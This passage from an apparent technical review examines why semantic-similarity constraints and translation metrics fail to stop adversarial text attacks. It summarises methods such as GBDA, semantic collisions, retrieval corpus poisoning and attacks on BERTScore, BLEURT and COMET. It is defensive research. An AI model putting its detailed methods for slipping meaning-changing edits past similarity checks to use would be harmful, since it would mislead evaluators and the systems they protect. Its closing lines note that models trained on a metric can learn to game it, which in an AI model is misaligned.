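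A better threshold would not have reliably separated the altered instructions from the faithful ones, because their scores overlapped. The altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993. Even with a threshold tuned on the test texts themselves, the check's accuracy, averaged over altered and faithful texts, was 57% on the first of two test sets and 55% on the second. Guessing would give 50% on both. The check did worst on subtle changes. In the first set, every instruction in which "must" had become "should" scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

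Frias then built 80 pairs in which reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap. The encoders looked much better on these pairs. The two best, bge and mxbai, separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, although the encoder in the audited system stayed close to chance. Frias also compared reversals that shared many words with paraphrases that shared few. In 13 of 18 combinations of encoder setup and task, every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase, and the other five came close. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 10 pairs of each type per task and only one person labelled them.

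The comparison at equal word overlap matters most for word-swap attacks, because all their candidates share most words with the original. A well-chosen encoder should do better on this comparison than USE did in Chiang and Lee's test. But even at an AUC of 0.90, a randomly chosen reversal scores higher than a randomly chosen paraphrase one time in ten, which is a high rate when an attack can try up to 50 replacements for each word.

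Attacks that rewrite whole sentences can produce both pairs that share many words and pairs that share few. In Frias's data, the best thresholds for these two kinds of pair differed by 0.11 to 0.56 on the cosine scale. A single fixed threshold that admits rewrites with the same meaning will therefore also admit most one-word changes that reverse the meaning.

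## Searches that optimise the similarity score along with the attack

TextFooler first proposes replacement words and then computes their similarity scores, so it can use the scores only to reject candidates it has already found. Other attacks include the score in the objective that the search minimises, so they balance similarity against attack success at every step.

### Filters and penalties

Let ℓ(x′) be the attack loss, a number that falls as the victim model moves towards a wrong answer. An attack that uses the score as a filter tries to

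minimise ℓ(x′) subject to S(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where S is the similarity score and ε the threshold. An attack that uses it as a penalty tries to

minimise ℓ(x′) + λ(1 − S(x, x′)),

where the weight λ sets the price of lost similarity.

A filter with a threshold of 0.85 treats scores of 0.86 and 0.99 alike and rejects a text that scores 0.84, however well it fools the victim model. A penalty sets no minimum score unless the attacker also filters the finished text. With a penalty weight of λ = 10, a drop in similarity from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 1.5 to the objective, so the search accepts the drop whenever it lowers the attack loss by more than 1.5.

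### A gradient-based attack

The best-known attack with a similarity penalty is GBDA, short for Gradient-based Distributional Attack, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built for attackers with full access to the victim model. It minimises

L = attack loss + λ₁ × improbability + λ₂ × (1 − BERTScore recall).

The attack loss measures how far the victim's raw score for the correct label exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong label. It reaches zero once the wrong label leads by a set margin. After that, only the fluency and similarity penalties affect the search, moving the text back towards fluent English and the original wording. The fluency penalty grows as the text becomes less probable under a language model. The similarity penalty uses the recall half of BERTScore, with rare words weighted more heavily, and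 takes its token vectors from the same language model.

The program minimises L by gradient descent, which requires knowing how a tiny change to the input would change the loss. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, because no word lies 1% of the way from "worry" to "hell". Guo and colleagues therefore give each position in the text a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, such as 90% "worry" and 10% "hell", and feed the models the matching weighted average of word vectors. A small change in the probabilities changes that average slightly, and all three terms of L change smoothly with it. A single gradient then shows, for every position and every word in the vocabulary, whether raising that word's probability would lower L.

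Once the probabilities have settled, the program draws real texts from them, up to 100 per input, until one fools the victim model. Guo and colleagues note that an attacker could filter the texts at this stage, but they check only that the model answers wrongly.

The weights determine how much similarity the search gives up. Guo and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and chose λ₂ between 20 and 200 using held-out data. At a weight of 20, a change that lowers recall by 0.01 adds 0.2 to the loss, and at 200 it adds 2. They also varied λ₂ between 10 and 50 in attacks that optimised texts on one model and tried them on others. Lower weights produced more aggressive changes, which fooled the other models in fewer queries. In the preprint, they describe this as a trade-off between similarity, success and number of queries. They don't report comparing any weight with human judgements of meaning.

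### What the attack achieved

The attack nearly always succeeded against BERT. The similarity column gives the average USE cosine between original and changed texts.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (encyclopaedia topics) | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.80 |
| AG News | 95.1% | 3.5% | 0.80 |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.4% | 0.94 |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 1.8% | 0.96 |
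| MultiNLI, hypothesis changed | 84.6% | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| MultiNLI, premise changed | 84.6% | 11.3% | 0.86 |

The AG News figures imply an attack success rate of about 96%. The attack also reduced the accuracy of the other two victim models, GPT-2 and the multilingual model XLM, to 13.5% or less on every dataset.

USE, which scored the final texts, played no part in the optimisation, so the search could not have raised those scores by exploiting quirks specific to its own similarity model. The scores can still be wrong where the two models share a weakness, as they do on antonyms.

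USE similarity is also a poor basis for comparing attacks, because some of them use it in their search. *TextHacker* (2022) reports that its attack had higher USE similarity than two attacks that search without USE and lower similarity than two that search with it. Guo and colleagues compared GBDA with TextFooler and BAE, which both constrain USE similarity, and with BERT-Attack. For this test they optimised GBDA's texts on GPT-2 and tried them on BERT. BAE had the highest USE similarity on every dataset, including 0.75 on AG News against 0.69 for GBDA. Yet Hauser and colleagues' judges gave BAE's substitutions the worst ratings.

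The paper's examples suggest that many of GBDA's texts don't keep their meaning either. In an entailment pair about water quality, the attack changes "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" to "There is varying assigned value". BERT's answer changes from contradiction to entailment, which is reasonable for the new sentence because the premise refers to official limits on pesticides. In a news item, accession talks between the European Commission and Turkey become talks between "the eurozone Union" and Barcelona. In an item in the preprint, a forecast about "personal computers" becomes one about "personal consumers", and the victim's answer changes from science to business. Guo and colleagues write that their changes preserve "most of the original sentence's meaning", but this is hard to accept for the pesticide sentence, where replacing "no" reverses the claim.

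In the human evaluation of GBDA, crowd workers saw an original Yelp text and an altered one and had ten seconds to pick the altered one. They succeeded 76.06% of the time for GBDA and 78.04% for BAE, where guessing would give 50%. With roughly 3,000 judgements in total, the difference between the attacks could easily be chance. People could often spot the changes made by either attack, but the test didn't measure whether those changes preserved the text's meaning or label. *SemAttack* (2022), which presents another attack, asked people to label the texts instead. They were right on 93.9% of altered Yelp sentences, about two points below their result on clean ones, though the sample had only 50 of each.

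### A penalty without gradients

An attacker can optimise a similarity score without gradients. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, penalise low BERTScore in an attack whose only access to the victim model is its probability for each label. The attack rewrites whole sentences instead of swapping words.

The search uses a model that can compress a sentence into a vector and turn a vector back into a sentence. It adds random noise to the original sentence's vector, decodes 20 new sentences, and scores each one by the attack loss plus λ(1 − BERTScore recall). It then shifts the noise towards the sentences with lower scores and repeats, up to 50 times. The search needs only the value of BERTScore for each sentence, so any similarity metric that returns a number could replace BERTScore.

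| Victim: BERT | Attack success | USE similarity | Best rival's success | That rival's USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 81.2% | 0.721 | 75.2% | 0.558 |
| IMDB | 62.2% | 0.649 | 54.7% | 0.456 |
| Yelp | 66.9% | 0.713 | 52.8% | 0.478 |

Moraffah and Liu evaluated similarity with USE because it differs from BERTScore, the metric in their objective. To test the penalty, they varied its weight λ from 0 to 2 in attacks on RoBERTa. As λ rose, the success rate fell and USE similarity increased, so the optimiser was not just finding texts that score well on BERTScore alone. However, both scores rise when a rewrite keeps more of the original words, so their agreement doesn't prove that meaning survived, and no human judges checked the texts.

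The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. A separate comparison of search methods is supposed to omit the similarity penalty, but its success rates and USE scores for the full attack on AG News and IMDB are identical to those in the main results. Either the main results also omit the penalty, or the comparison includes it.

The preferred weights of 0.5 and 1 also look small. If the BERTScore came from RoBERTa-large without rescaling, replacing the original with an unrelated sentence would lower the score from 1 to about 0.83, which adds 0.17 to the loss at a weight of 1. The attack loss is a difference of log-probabilities, so a rewrite offsets that increase if it cuts the ratio of the correct label's probability to its closest rival's by 16%. The penalty can do little to restrain the search until a rewrite fools the victim model. After that, the attack loss is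 zero and the penalty favours the more similar of the successful rewrites.

Using recall adds a weakness, because it doesn't count new words that match nothing in the original. GBDA can't exploit this because it only replaces tokens. But a sentence-level rewrite can add a "not" while keeping every original word, and recall will fall only as much as the "not" changes the other words' vectors.

### Where the two models disagree

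A theoretical paper describes what such searches look for. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, treat small rewordings of a text as directions u and compare how far each one moves the victim's vector and the similarity model's vector. The most useful direction for an attacker maximises

(uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu),

where the numerator is the squared distance that the victim's vector moves and the denominator is the squared distance for the similarity model. If a rewording moves the victim by 1 and the similarity model by 0.1, the ratio is 100.

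A high ratio can mean that the victim model overreacts to a harmless change, which is the error that attacks are meant to expose, or that the similarity model underreacts to a real change in meaning. The theory assumes that the similarity model is correct, so it counts both as weaknesses of the victim. GBDA's change from "no" to "varying" looks like an underreaction by the similarity model. If the similarity model doesn't react to a change at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no upper limit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari have to exclude or adjust such directions to get a finite answer, but nothing in an attack's objective steers the optimiser away from them.

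They also tested how much of this weakness an ordinary search finds. The victim was FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, and the similarity model was a small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The paraphrases came from the attack in *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Can Turetken, 2024), which combines GPT-4o with a loss based on embedding similarity. With up to 40 paraphrases for each of 185 sentences, the search changed FinBERT's answer for about 39% of the sentences, whereas the theory predicted about 97%. Part of the gap arises because the theory overestimates how much real paraphrases change FinBERT's output. The rest arises because 40 paraphrases can cover only a few directions, so a short search that fails is weak evidence that no successful text exists.

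### Semantic collisions

In the limiting case, the search drops the victim model and optimises only similarity. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, looked for texts that are unrelated to an input but that a model judges equivalent to it. They describe these "semantic collisions" as the inverse of adversarial examples, because different inputs produce similar outputs instead of similar inputs producing different ones. If that judging model served as a constraint in an attack, a collision would be a second-order adversarial example.

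The experiments covered four tasks: identifying paraphrases, ranking articles for a query, choosing a reply in a dialogue, and picking the most important sentence of an article for a summary. The models were based on BERT, RoBERTa and similar networks, and the attacker had full access to them. To keep the collisions unrelated to the input, the program excluded the input's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model rated closest to the input.

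The simplest search optimises similarity using word mixtures like GBDA's, converts the mixtures into real words and repeats, but it produces gibberish. A second version adds a penalty for text that isn't fluent. In a third, a language model writes the text while the similarity score influences which words it chooses.

| Task | Success means | No fluency term | Fluency penalty | Steered language model |
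|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, news sentences | accepted as a paraphrase | 97.8% | 81.0% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrase, Quora questions | accepted as a paraphrase | 97.3% | 91.1% | 88.8% |
| Retrieval | irrelevant article enters the top 10 | 49.9% | 20.6% | 12.3% |
| Reply suggestion | ranked first | 99.8% | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Summarisation | ranked first | 99.4% | 90.7% | 30.4% |

For retrieval, the program inserted collisions into articles that had ranked between 900th and 1,000th. For reply suggestion, the table covers the simpler of two dialogue models, which compares texts using one vector for each, much as a sentence encoder does.

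The models gave unconstrained collisions, which are gibberish, higher average similarity scores than real paraphrases. The averages were 0.98 for collisions and 0.90 for paraphrases on Quora questions, and 0.93 and 0.87 on news sentences. A stricter threshold would therefore remove many real paraphrases before it removed most of the collisions.

One input asks whether cannabis oil cures cancer or the sellers are "hoaxing". The collision begins "Pay off your mortgage" and continues with unconnected words, including "Seller" and "marijuana", so the exclusion list didn't remove every related word. The collision is clearly not a paraphrase of the input, but some of the similarity is real.

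Song and colleagues checked unrelatedness with BERTScore instead of human judges. Unconstrained collisions for the news sentences averaged −0.22, while true paraphrases averaged 0.66. The negative average suggests that they rescaled the scores, since raw ones rarely fall that low. BERTScore easily separated these collisions from paraphrases, but the search had optimised a different model, and the result might have been different if it had optimised BERTScore.

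Other evidence shows that collisions are specific to particular models. Of the unconstrained collisions built for one BERT paraphrase classifier, 64.5% also fooled a second BERT classifier trained from a different random start, but none fooled a RoBERTa classifier. A second similarity model from a different family would therefore have blocked all of them. This is a good reason to judge texts with a model outside the attack's objective, though such a check protects less once attackers know about the second model, because they can add its score to the objective.

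### Fluency filters and other defences

The obvious defence is to reject text that reads like gibberish. Song and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and set a limit that removed 90% of the collisions. They then measured how much genuine text the same limit would remove.

| Genuine text lost | No fluency term | Fluency penalty | Steered language model |
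|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, news sentences | 0.0% | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Paraphrase, Quora questions | 0.0% | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| Retrieval | 0.8% | 29.3% | 13.7% |
| Reply suggestion | 5.2% | 76.5% | 93.8% |
| Summarisation | 3.1% | 52.8% | 59.8% |

The filter works well against searches that ignore fluency but badly against those that optimise it. The collisions in the middle column also show that text can have low perplexity without being good English. They often end in long runs of "to" or "of", which are easy for a language model to predict but which a reader would notice at once.

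Song and colleagues propose two further defences but test neither. A classifier could learn to recognise machine-generated text, although an attacker who knows the classifier could optimise against it too. The similarity model could also train on collisions, but generating new ones throughout training would be slow.

Later work has repeated the basic finding on newer encoders. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) trains a model to produce documents that share few words with a target document but lie close to it in embedding space. *TROPT* (2026) compares how well 14 optimisers raise embedding similarity on four encoders, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, November 2026) reports average cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.93 between real queries and meaningless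 strings optimised to match them, across three current text encoders.

### Selection and optimisation

An ordinary attack proposes words from a fixed list without targeting the constraint's weak points, but the constraint still wrongly accepts some words that change the meaning. For example, if a constraint wrongly accepts 1% of such candidates and its errors are independent, an attack that tries 50 of them has about a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted.

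Optimisation changes the candidate texts, moving them towards a higher similarity score at each step. How often the metric errs on typical texts therefore matters much less than whether high-scoring bad texts exist and whether the search can reach them. A penalised attack such as GBDA lies between the two cases. It doesn't specifically search for changes in meaning, but a change in meaning that barely lowers the similarity score and correctly changes the victim model's prediction reduces the loss just as well as a real error by the victim model does.

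Accuracy on natural text pairs does not predict either rate. The Quora paraphrase classifier in Song and colleagues' experiments was 91.6% accurate on ordinary questions but accepted 97.3% of unconstrained collisions. A simpler search that flips one word at a time succeeded against the same classifier 54.8% of the time, so the failure rate depended heavily on the search. Selecting among candidates causes a milder form of the same problem, because an attack's candidates differ from natural pairs and the attack needs only one of them to pass.

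Access to the model is less of an obstacle here than in an attack on a company's search engine, where full knowledge of the model is a strong assumption. Researchers who run a text attack usually compute the similarity constraint on their own machines, so they can optimise against it if they choose to.

### What collisions leave open

Collisions don't show how often published word-substitution attacks produce invalid examples. A collision replaces the whole text, while most substitution attacks keep most of the original words and so can't produce texts like the mortgage sentence. In addition, Song and colleagues attacked models trained for particular tasks, not USE or BERTScore used as constraints.

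Staying close to the original wording doesn't guarantee the same label, though. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) changed about 6% of the words in AG News items. Volunteers rated the results 0.86 out of 1 for similarity but chose the correct label only 77% of the time. Some of these errors may be ordinary labelling mistakes, since the evaluation doesn't report how often volunteers labelled the unaltered items correctly.

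## Small edits to translations: attacks on BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET

An attack on a sentiment classifier can use a similarity score as its constraint because the classifier and the similarity model measure different things. This no longer works when the victim model is itself a similarity metric. Suppose an attack edits one word of a translation, and BLEURT's score drops sharply while a sentence encoder still places the edited translation close to the original. Either the edit was harmless and BLEURT's score dropped too much, or the edit changed the meaning and the encoder failed to detect it. The two scores alone aren't enough to determine which is true.

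Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, describe this circularity and try two ways around it. In their main experiment, they drop the similarity constraint and ask people how much worse the edited translations are. In a second experiment, they use BERTScore as both victim and constraint, and look for edits on which its scores conflict.

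### Searching for large drops

Huang and Baldwin took 19,000 German-to-English translations by systems that competed in WMT, an annual machine-translation contest, in 2012, 2017 and 2022. Each translation came with its German source and a human reference translation. Because BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET use different scales, Huang and Baldwin converted each metric's scores to standard deviations from its average on these translations.

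An edited translation qualified if its score fell by more than one standard deviation and its perplexity under GPT-2 rose by no more than 10. The perplexity limit was meant to keep the text fluent, but nothing checked whether its meaning had changed. The table gives the share of translations for which each attack found a qualifying edit, pooled over the three years. The shares differ between years by at most eight percentage points.

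| Attack | What it does | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | replaces, inserts or merges words, using a language model to fill the gaps | 99.1% | 99.3% | 20.6% |
| Faster Genetic | swaps words for near neighbours among synonym vectors | 74.4% | 77.1% | 11.9% |
| Input Reduction | deletes words | 40.6% | 32.1% | 51.0% |
| DeepWordBug | changes letters | 9.2% | 9.1% | 13.5% |

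These percentages aren't error rates, because many of the edits change the translation's meaning, and a good metric should then give a lower score. CLARE normally requires a minimum cosine similarity, but Huang and Baldwin removed that requirement, so the attack could insert any word that a language model rated as likely. COMET's 20.6% could mean that it penalizes fewer harmless edits, or that it fails to penalize more of the edits that change the meaning.

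Huang and Baldwin infer from the last row that all three metrics are insensitive to changed letters, but the perplexity limit may explain the low rates. Typing errors make a text much less predictable to GPT-2, so the limit probably excluded most heavily misspelled candidates.

Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022), in *Layer or Representation Space*, had already tested BERTScore on character noise without such a limit. They gave each letter in the reference translations a 30% chance of being replaced by a look-alike symbol. BERTScore's average correlation with human judgements fell from 0.318 to 0.033 when it used BERT-base, but only from 0.290 to 0.264 when it used ByT5-small, which reads text byte by byte. BERTScore can therefore be very sensitive to spelling, depending on the model behind it and the amount of noise.

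### What people thought of the edits

Ten fluent English speakers used a continuous slider to rate how fully each translation expressed the meaning of the reference. They saw the original and edited versions side by side, in random order, with the changed words highlighted. Huang and Baldwin expected this layout to make people exaggerate the difference, which would make it harder to find that the metrics were too harsh. About a third of the batches failed a check for careless answers. The rest supplied at least three ratings for each of 2,800 pairs.

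The three metrics, three years and four attacks give 36 combinations. In 25 of them, the metric's scores fell significantly further than people's ratings did, which Huang and Baldwin call overpenalisation. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about two such results.

In one example, the system's translation says "I don't have an oven, just a large pot", and the attack changes "pot" to "casserole". COMET's score falls by 2.444 standard deviations, from 2.081 to −0.363, while the average human rating falls by 0.951, from 1.225 to 0.274. People evidently thought the edit did some harm, which is reasonable because "casserole" can mean a meal, and a casserole dish usually goes in an oven, which the speaker doesn't have. But they still rated the edited translation above their average, whereas COMET scored it below the average machine translation.

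The comparison probably exaggerates how much the metrics overpenalise edits, because the search selected edits by how far the metric's score fell. Suppose a certain kind of edit should lower the score by 0.8, and a metric lowers it by 0.3 in half of all cases and by 1.3 in the other half. The metric is right on average, but a search that keeps only drops above 1 will collect only the 1.3s. People's ratings of those edits will still fall by about 0.8, so the metric will appear to overpenalise this kind of edit. The experiment shows that a search can find overpenalised edits, but not that the metrics overpenalise ordinary ones.

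By contrast, *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) reports that paraphrasing and synonym replacement in Indian languages had minimal effect on COMET's scores. These edits were not found through an adversarial search.

The units also differ slightly. One unit on COMET's scale is the spread of scores among unedited translations, while one unit on the human scale is the spread of all of a person's ratings, including those of edited translations. If the edits widen the spread of ratings, the same loss of meaning is a smaller number on the human scale.

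Huang and Baldwin give an average length of 22.5 words for all translations with a qualifying edit. The 500 on which people and metrics disagreed most were slightly shorter, averaging 19.5 words. One changed word makes up a larger share of a shorter text, but Huang and Baldwin consider the difference in length too small to explain much of the disagreement.

The year of the translations mattered more. On the 2022 translations, the best of the three sets, CLARE and the genetic attack lowered BLEURT's correlation with human ratings by more than 0.2 and COMET's by more than 0.4. Huang and Baldwin suggest that the two metrics can't easily score a good translation with one small flaw because they were trained on ratings from earlier years. This is a concern when the metrics are used as constraints, because the texts they score are then mostly good sentences with a few altered words.

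### BERTScore against itself

The second experiment needs no human ratings. BERTScore can compare any two texts, so Huang and Baldwin used it to compare the original translation x, the edited translation x′ and the reference r with one another. With B for the normalised BERTScore, they looked for edits that met both of these conditions:

B(x, x) − B(x′, x) < 0.3

B(x, r) − B(x′, r) > 0.4.

The first condition requires the edited translation to score almost as high against the original translation as the original does against itself. The second requires the edit to lower the score against the reference by a noticeably larger amount. Huang and Baldwin call a metric self-inconsistent if it allows both, since two nearly identical texts should score nearly the same against a third.

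In one example, the attack inserts "good" before "Latin American ingredients" in a clumsy sentence about music. The score against the original drops by 0.27, and the score against the reference drops by 0.40. A true distance could not behave like this. If two towns are 0.27 miles apart, their distances to a third town can differ by at most 0.27 miles.

Such edits were rare in a sample of 4,000 translations.

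| Attack | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 3.68% | 5.78% | 2.55% |
| Faster Genetic | 0.83% | 1.58% | 0.98% |
| Input Reduction | 1.28% | 0.23% | 0.38% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low rates don't show that BERTScore is usually right, because a metric that failed to detect a missing "not" in both comparisons would pass this test perfectly. The limits were also strict, since an allowance of 0.3 covers only about a seventh of the 2.127 standard deviations between the average translation and an exact match.

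Cosine similarity can produce inconsistencies by itself, even without a mistake about language. If an edit turns a vector by 10 degrees, its cosine with the original vector falls from 1 to 0.985, but its cosine with a reference vector that was 45 degrees away can fall from 0.707 to 0.574, about nine times as much. This happens because cosine changes slowly near 0 degrees and faster at larger angles. BERTScore averages cosines, so it probably inherits some of this behaviour.

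A constraint compares the changed text with its own original, so it operates in the flat region. Huang and Baldwin measured the overpenalisation drops against an independent reference, so their results are an imperfect guide to constraints. Inserting "good" lowered the score by a third less when the comparison was with the original.

They also tried the test on BLEURT, averaging its scores over both orders of the two texts, and found no successful attacks in 1,000 translations. BLEURT gave a much lower score when the edited text was the reference than when it was the candidate. Using the original as the reference, as is usual, therefore gives the higher score, which makes the constraint more lenient.

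### A different ranking on 440 translations

Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had attacked metrics a year earlier, in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), and obtained a different order. They divided each metric's scores for German-to-English translations from WMT 2019 into thirds and kept the 440 translations that scored in the top third on every metric. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score to the bottom third.

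BERT-Attack and TextFooler succeeded most often against supervised metrics, which, like BLEURT, are trained on human ratings. They succeeded less often against BERTScore and least often against metrics that count shared words or letters. TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler, seldom succeeded against any metric, and its highest success rate was 22%, against the supervised metric TransQuest. In Huang and Baldwin's experiment, by contrast, CLARE succeeded about equally often against BERTScore and BLEURT, and far less often against COMET.

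The constraints may account for part of the difference. Leiter and colleagues kept each attack's own constraints and found that the supervised metrics dropped after fewer word changes than BERTScore did. BERTScore averages over all tokens, so it tends to fall gradually. A constraint that stops an attack after a few words would therefore protect BERTScore more than BLEURT. Without a similarity constraint, CLARE could keep editing for up to ten steps, which was nearly always enough to bring down BERTScore too.

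The goals also respond differently to outliers, because a few terrible translations can greatly increase a standard deviation, whereas thirds depend only on rank. If a metric spreads 95% of its scores evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 and gives the other 5% of translations a score of −1, the standard deviation is 0.37, and an edit must lower the score by more than that to qualify under Huang and Baldwin's rule. Under Leiter's rule, a translation in the middle of the top third, at about 0.765, needs a drop of only about 0.1 to reach the bottom third. The same metric would therefore look more robust under Huang and Baldwin's rule than under Leiter's. A few very low scores could explain COMET's low rates, but Huang and Baldwin don't report how its scores were distributed.

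Even within their table, the robustness ranking depends on the attack. Of the three metrics, COMET's score is the hardest to change by replacing words and the easiest to change by deleting them. Attack success rates therefore can't rank metrics by robustness unless the attack, goal and constraints are fixed.

The successful attacks in Leiter's experiment may not have produced wrong scores. Three of the researchers rated 240 edited translations, and on average they judged only about 9% to be as adequate as the originals. One attack changed "several hours a day" to "several calendar a dag", and another changed "too early for that" to "too after for that". A metric should give such sentences low scores. BLEURT's high attack success rate may mean that it responds to real damage sooner than BERTScore does.

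The 9% is a rough figure because Leiter and colleagues sampled only from the tenth of the texts that looked best on automatic measures and the tenth that looked worst. It is still close to what other researchers found when they asked people about the meaning of texts that had fooled classifiers. Leiter and colleagues add that an attack on a translation metric has fewer acceptable changes to choose from than an attack on a sentiment classifier, since changing "Bill is rich" to "Tom is rich" makes a translation wrong but doesn't affect its sentiment.

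### Errors that barely lower the score

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written translations and summaries in known ways and checked whether each metric's average score fell. A metric failed a test if the damaged texts scored at least as high as the intact ones, or if its scores stopped falling as the damage increased.

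Most metrics passed most tests, but several failed when He and colleagues cut off the end of a text. On summaries of news articles, BERTScore's F1 did not fall steadily as they cut more words, because its precision rose while its recall fell as it should. They think precision rises because different summaries of an article agree more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words with the weakest matches.

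Deleting half of a summary can slightly raise its F1 if the gain in precision outweighs the loss in recall. As an invented example, suppose the tokens in the first half match the reference at 0.92 and those in the second half at 0.84, so precision is 0.88, and suppose recall is also 0.88. Deleting the second half raises precision to 0.92. If recall falls to 0.85, F1 rises from 0.880 to 0.884.

All the metrics passed the same test on single-sentence translations from WMT, where the intact text and the reference were nearly identical. That resembles the comparison in a constraint, but a metric passes the test if its score falls at all, while a constraint rejects an edit only if the score falls below the threshold. For example, an attack could cut the last two tokens from a 20-token review in which those tokens reverse the verdict. If the other tokens match at 0.98 and the two missing ones have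 best matches of 0.85, precision is 0.98, recall is 0.967 and F1 is 0.973. A raw BERTScore threshold of 0.85 would accept the shortened review.

BLEURT can give a translation a higher score even as added repetition makes it worse. When He and colleagues added 10 copies of a translation's last four words, the average BLEURT score fell from 0.716 to 0.666, but with 30 copies it rose to 0.689.

COMET-QE, the variant of COMET that works without a reference, had more serious problems. It gave untranslated German sentences a slightly higher average score than correct English translations, 0.126 against 0.114. It also failed a test in which a language model replaced words one after another, much as CLARE does. In one case, "A security service monitors the curfew" became "The security force enforced the laws", and the score rose by about 3%. Standard COMET, which also uses a reference, passed both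 tests on the same translations.

He and colleagues also ran a small search against BERTScore. At each step, their program deleted or replaced whichever token kept BERTScore highest, stopping once it had changed a set share of the text. This is in effect a search for second-order adversarial examples, since no other victim model is involved. The program changed "seven" coworkers to "eight" and "he" to "they", and each edit moved the score by less than 0.3%. Scores on other metrics fell much further for the edited texts.

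When He et al. turned these discoveries into general rules, such as swapping all pronouns, the rules did not reliably fool BERTScore on other sentences. The weak points varied from text to text, so they are hard to list in advance, but an attack that searches each text separately doesn't need such a list.

### Newer translation metrics

Huang and Baldwin's experiment used versions of BLEURT and COMET from around 2020, and nobody appears to have repeated their attacks on newer metrics. Tests with planted errors suggest that the newer metrics have improved in some respects but still miss some kinds of error.

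*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) kept a machine translation fixed and corrupted the reference in seven ways. A metric failed on a sentence if it scored the translation higher against the corrupted reference than against the clean one. On average, BERTScore failed in 15% of cases, xCOMET-XXL (a later member of the COMET family) in 8%, and MetricX-24-XXL in 7%. Reversing a negation made each metric fail in only 4% to 7% of cases.

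The paper's main finding is that swapping one name in the reference for another made xCOMET fail on 38% of sentences, MetricX on 30% and BERTScore on 98%. The BERTScore figure is hard to accept as a measure of robustness. With names changed, chrF, a simple count of shared character sequences, rose by an average of 43 points, although a wrong name should not bring a reference closer to an independent translation. The gain was greatest when the fewest names had changed. This pattern would make sense if the program had compared each altered text with its own unaltered version. Until someone explains it, the results for names are weaker evidence than the other results.

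*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on both harmful and harmless edits, as they would be tested when used as a constraint. The harmful edits included changing "duke" to "king" and "I am" to "I was", while the harmless ones included changing how a name is written and dividing the sentences differently. The paper reports that no metric reliably detected wrong tenses or titles, but nearly all tolerated the harmless edits.

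Both conclusions depend on how they processed the scores. They standardised the drops within each metric, which ordinarily sets that metric's average drop to zero. A value below zero then means the drop was smaller than average for that metric, so the score may still have fallen. The values remain useful for comparing edits within one metric.

| Standardised drop | COMET-22 | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
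|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pronoun | +0.04 | −0.04 | +1.13 |
| Wrong title | −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Wrong tense | −0.45 | −0.32 | −0.15 |
| Chinese characters added after a name (harmless) | −0.49 | −0.63 | −0.31 |
| Name written differently (harmless) | −0.53 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Sentences divided differently (harmless) | −0.67 | −0.40 | −0.56 |

COMET's score fell about as much when "duke" was changed to "king" as when Chinese characters were added after a name, so a COMET threshold could hardly block the first edit and allow the second. MetricX did better. On average, it penalized each of the three errors in the table more than any of the harmless edits, although the gap was narrow for the tense error.

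XCOMET also gives high scores to some obviously bad translations. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports scores of 73.8% for empty translations and 82.0% for copies of the source text. Both would pass a minimum score of 0.7, though neither would work well as an adversarial example.

### What these errors would do in a constraint

A constraint that penalises edits too heavily causes false rejections. If a COMET constraint allowed a drop of 1.5 standard deviations, it would reject the "casserole" edit, even though the human rating fell by less than one standard deviation. For anyone who considers the edit acceptable, the constraint would discard a valid test of the victim model.

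A constraint that is insensitive to changes in meaning accepts edits it should reject. BERTScore changes little when "seven" coworkers becomes "eight", so it would allow that edit in an attack on a question-answering model. If the question asks how many coworkers there were, the correct answer after the edit is "eight", but the attack would wrongly count it as an error.

A single metric can have both faults, so no threshold fixes them together. BERTScore overpenalises some replaced words and hardly responds to others.

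False acceptances are also easier to notice than false rejections, because they end up among the attack's published successes, where readers can find them, as they did with TextFooler's. An attack usually discards the texts that fail its constraint, so to count false rejections, researchers would have to save a sample of those texts and ask people about them as well.

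## Training translators to maximise BLEURT, COMET and MetricX

Kim and colleagues chose in advance which seven kinds of damage to test, and a metric can pass such a test while having flaws it doesn't cover. Training a translation model to maximise a metric doesn't require anyone to list possible flaws first. The model generates translations, the metric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If some bad translations also score well, the model can learn to produce them, whatever is wrong with them.

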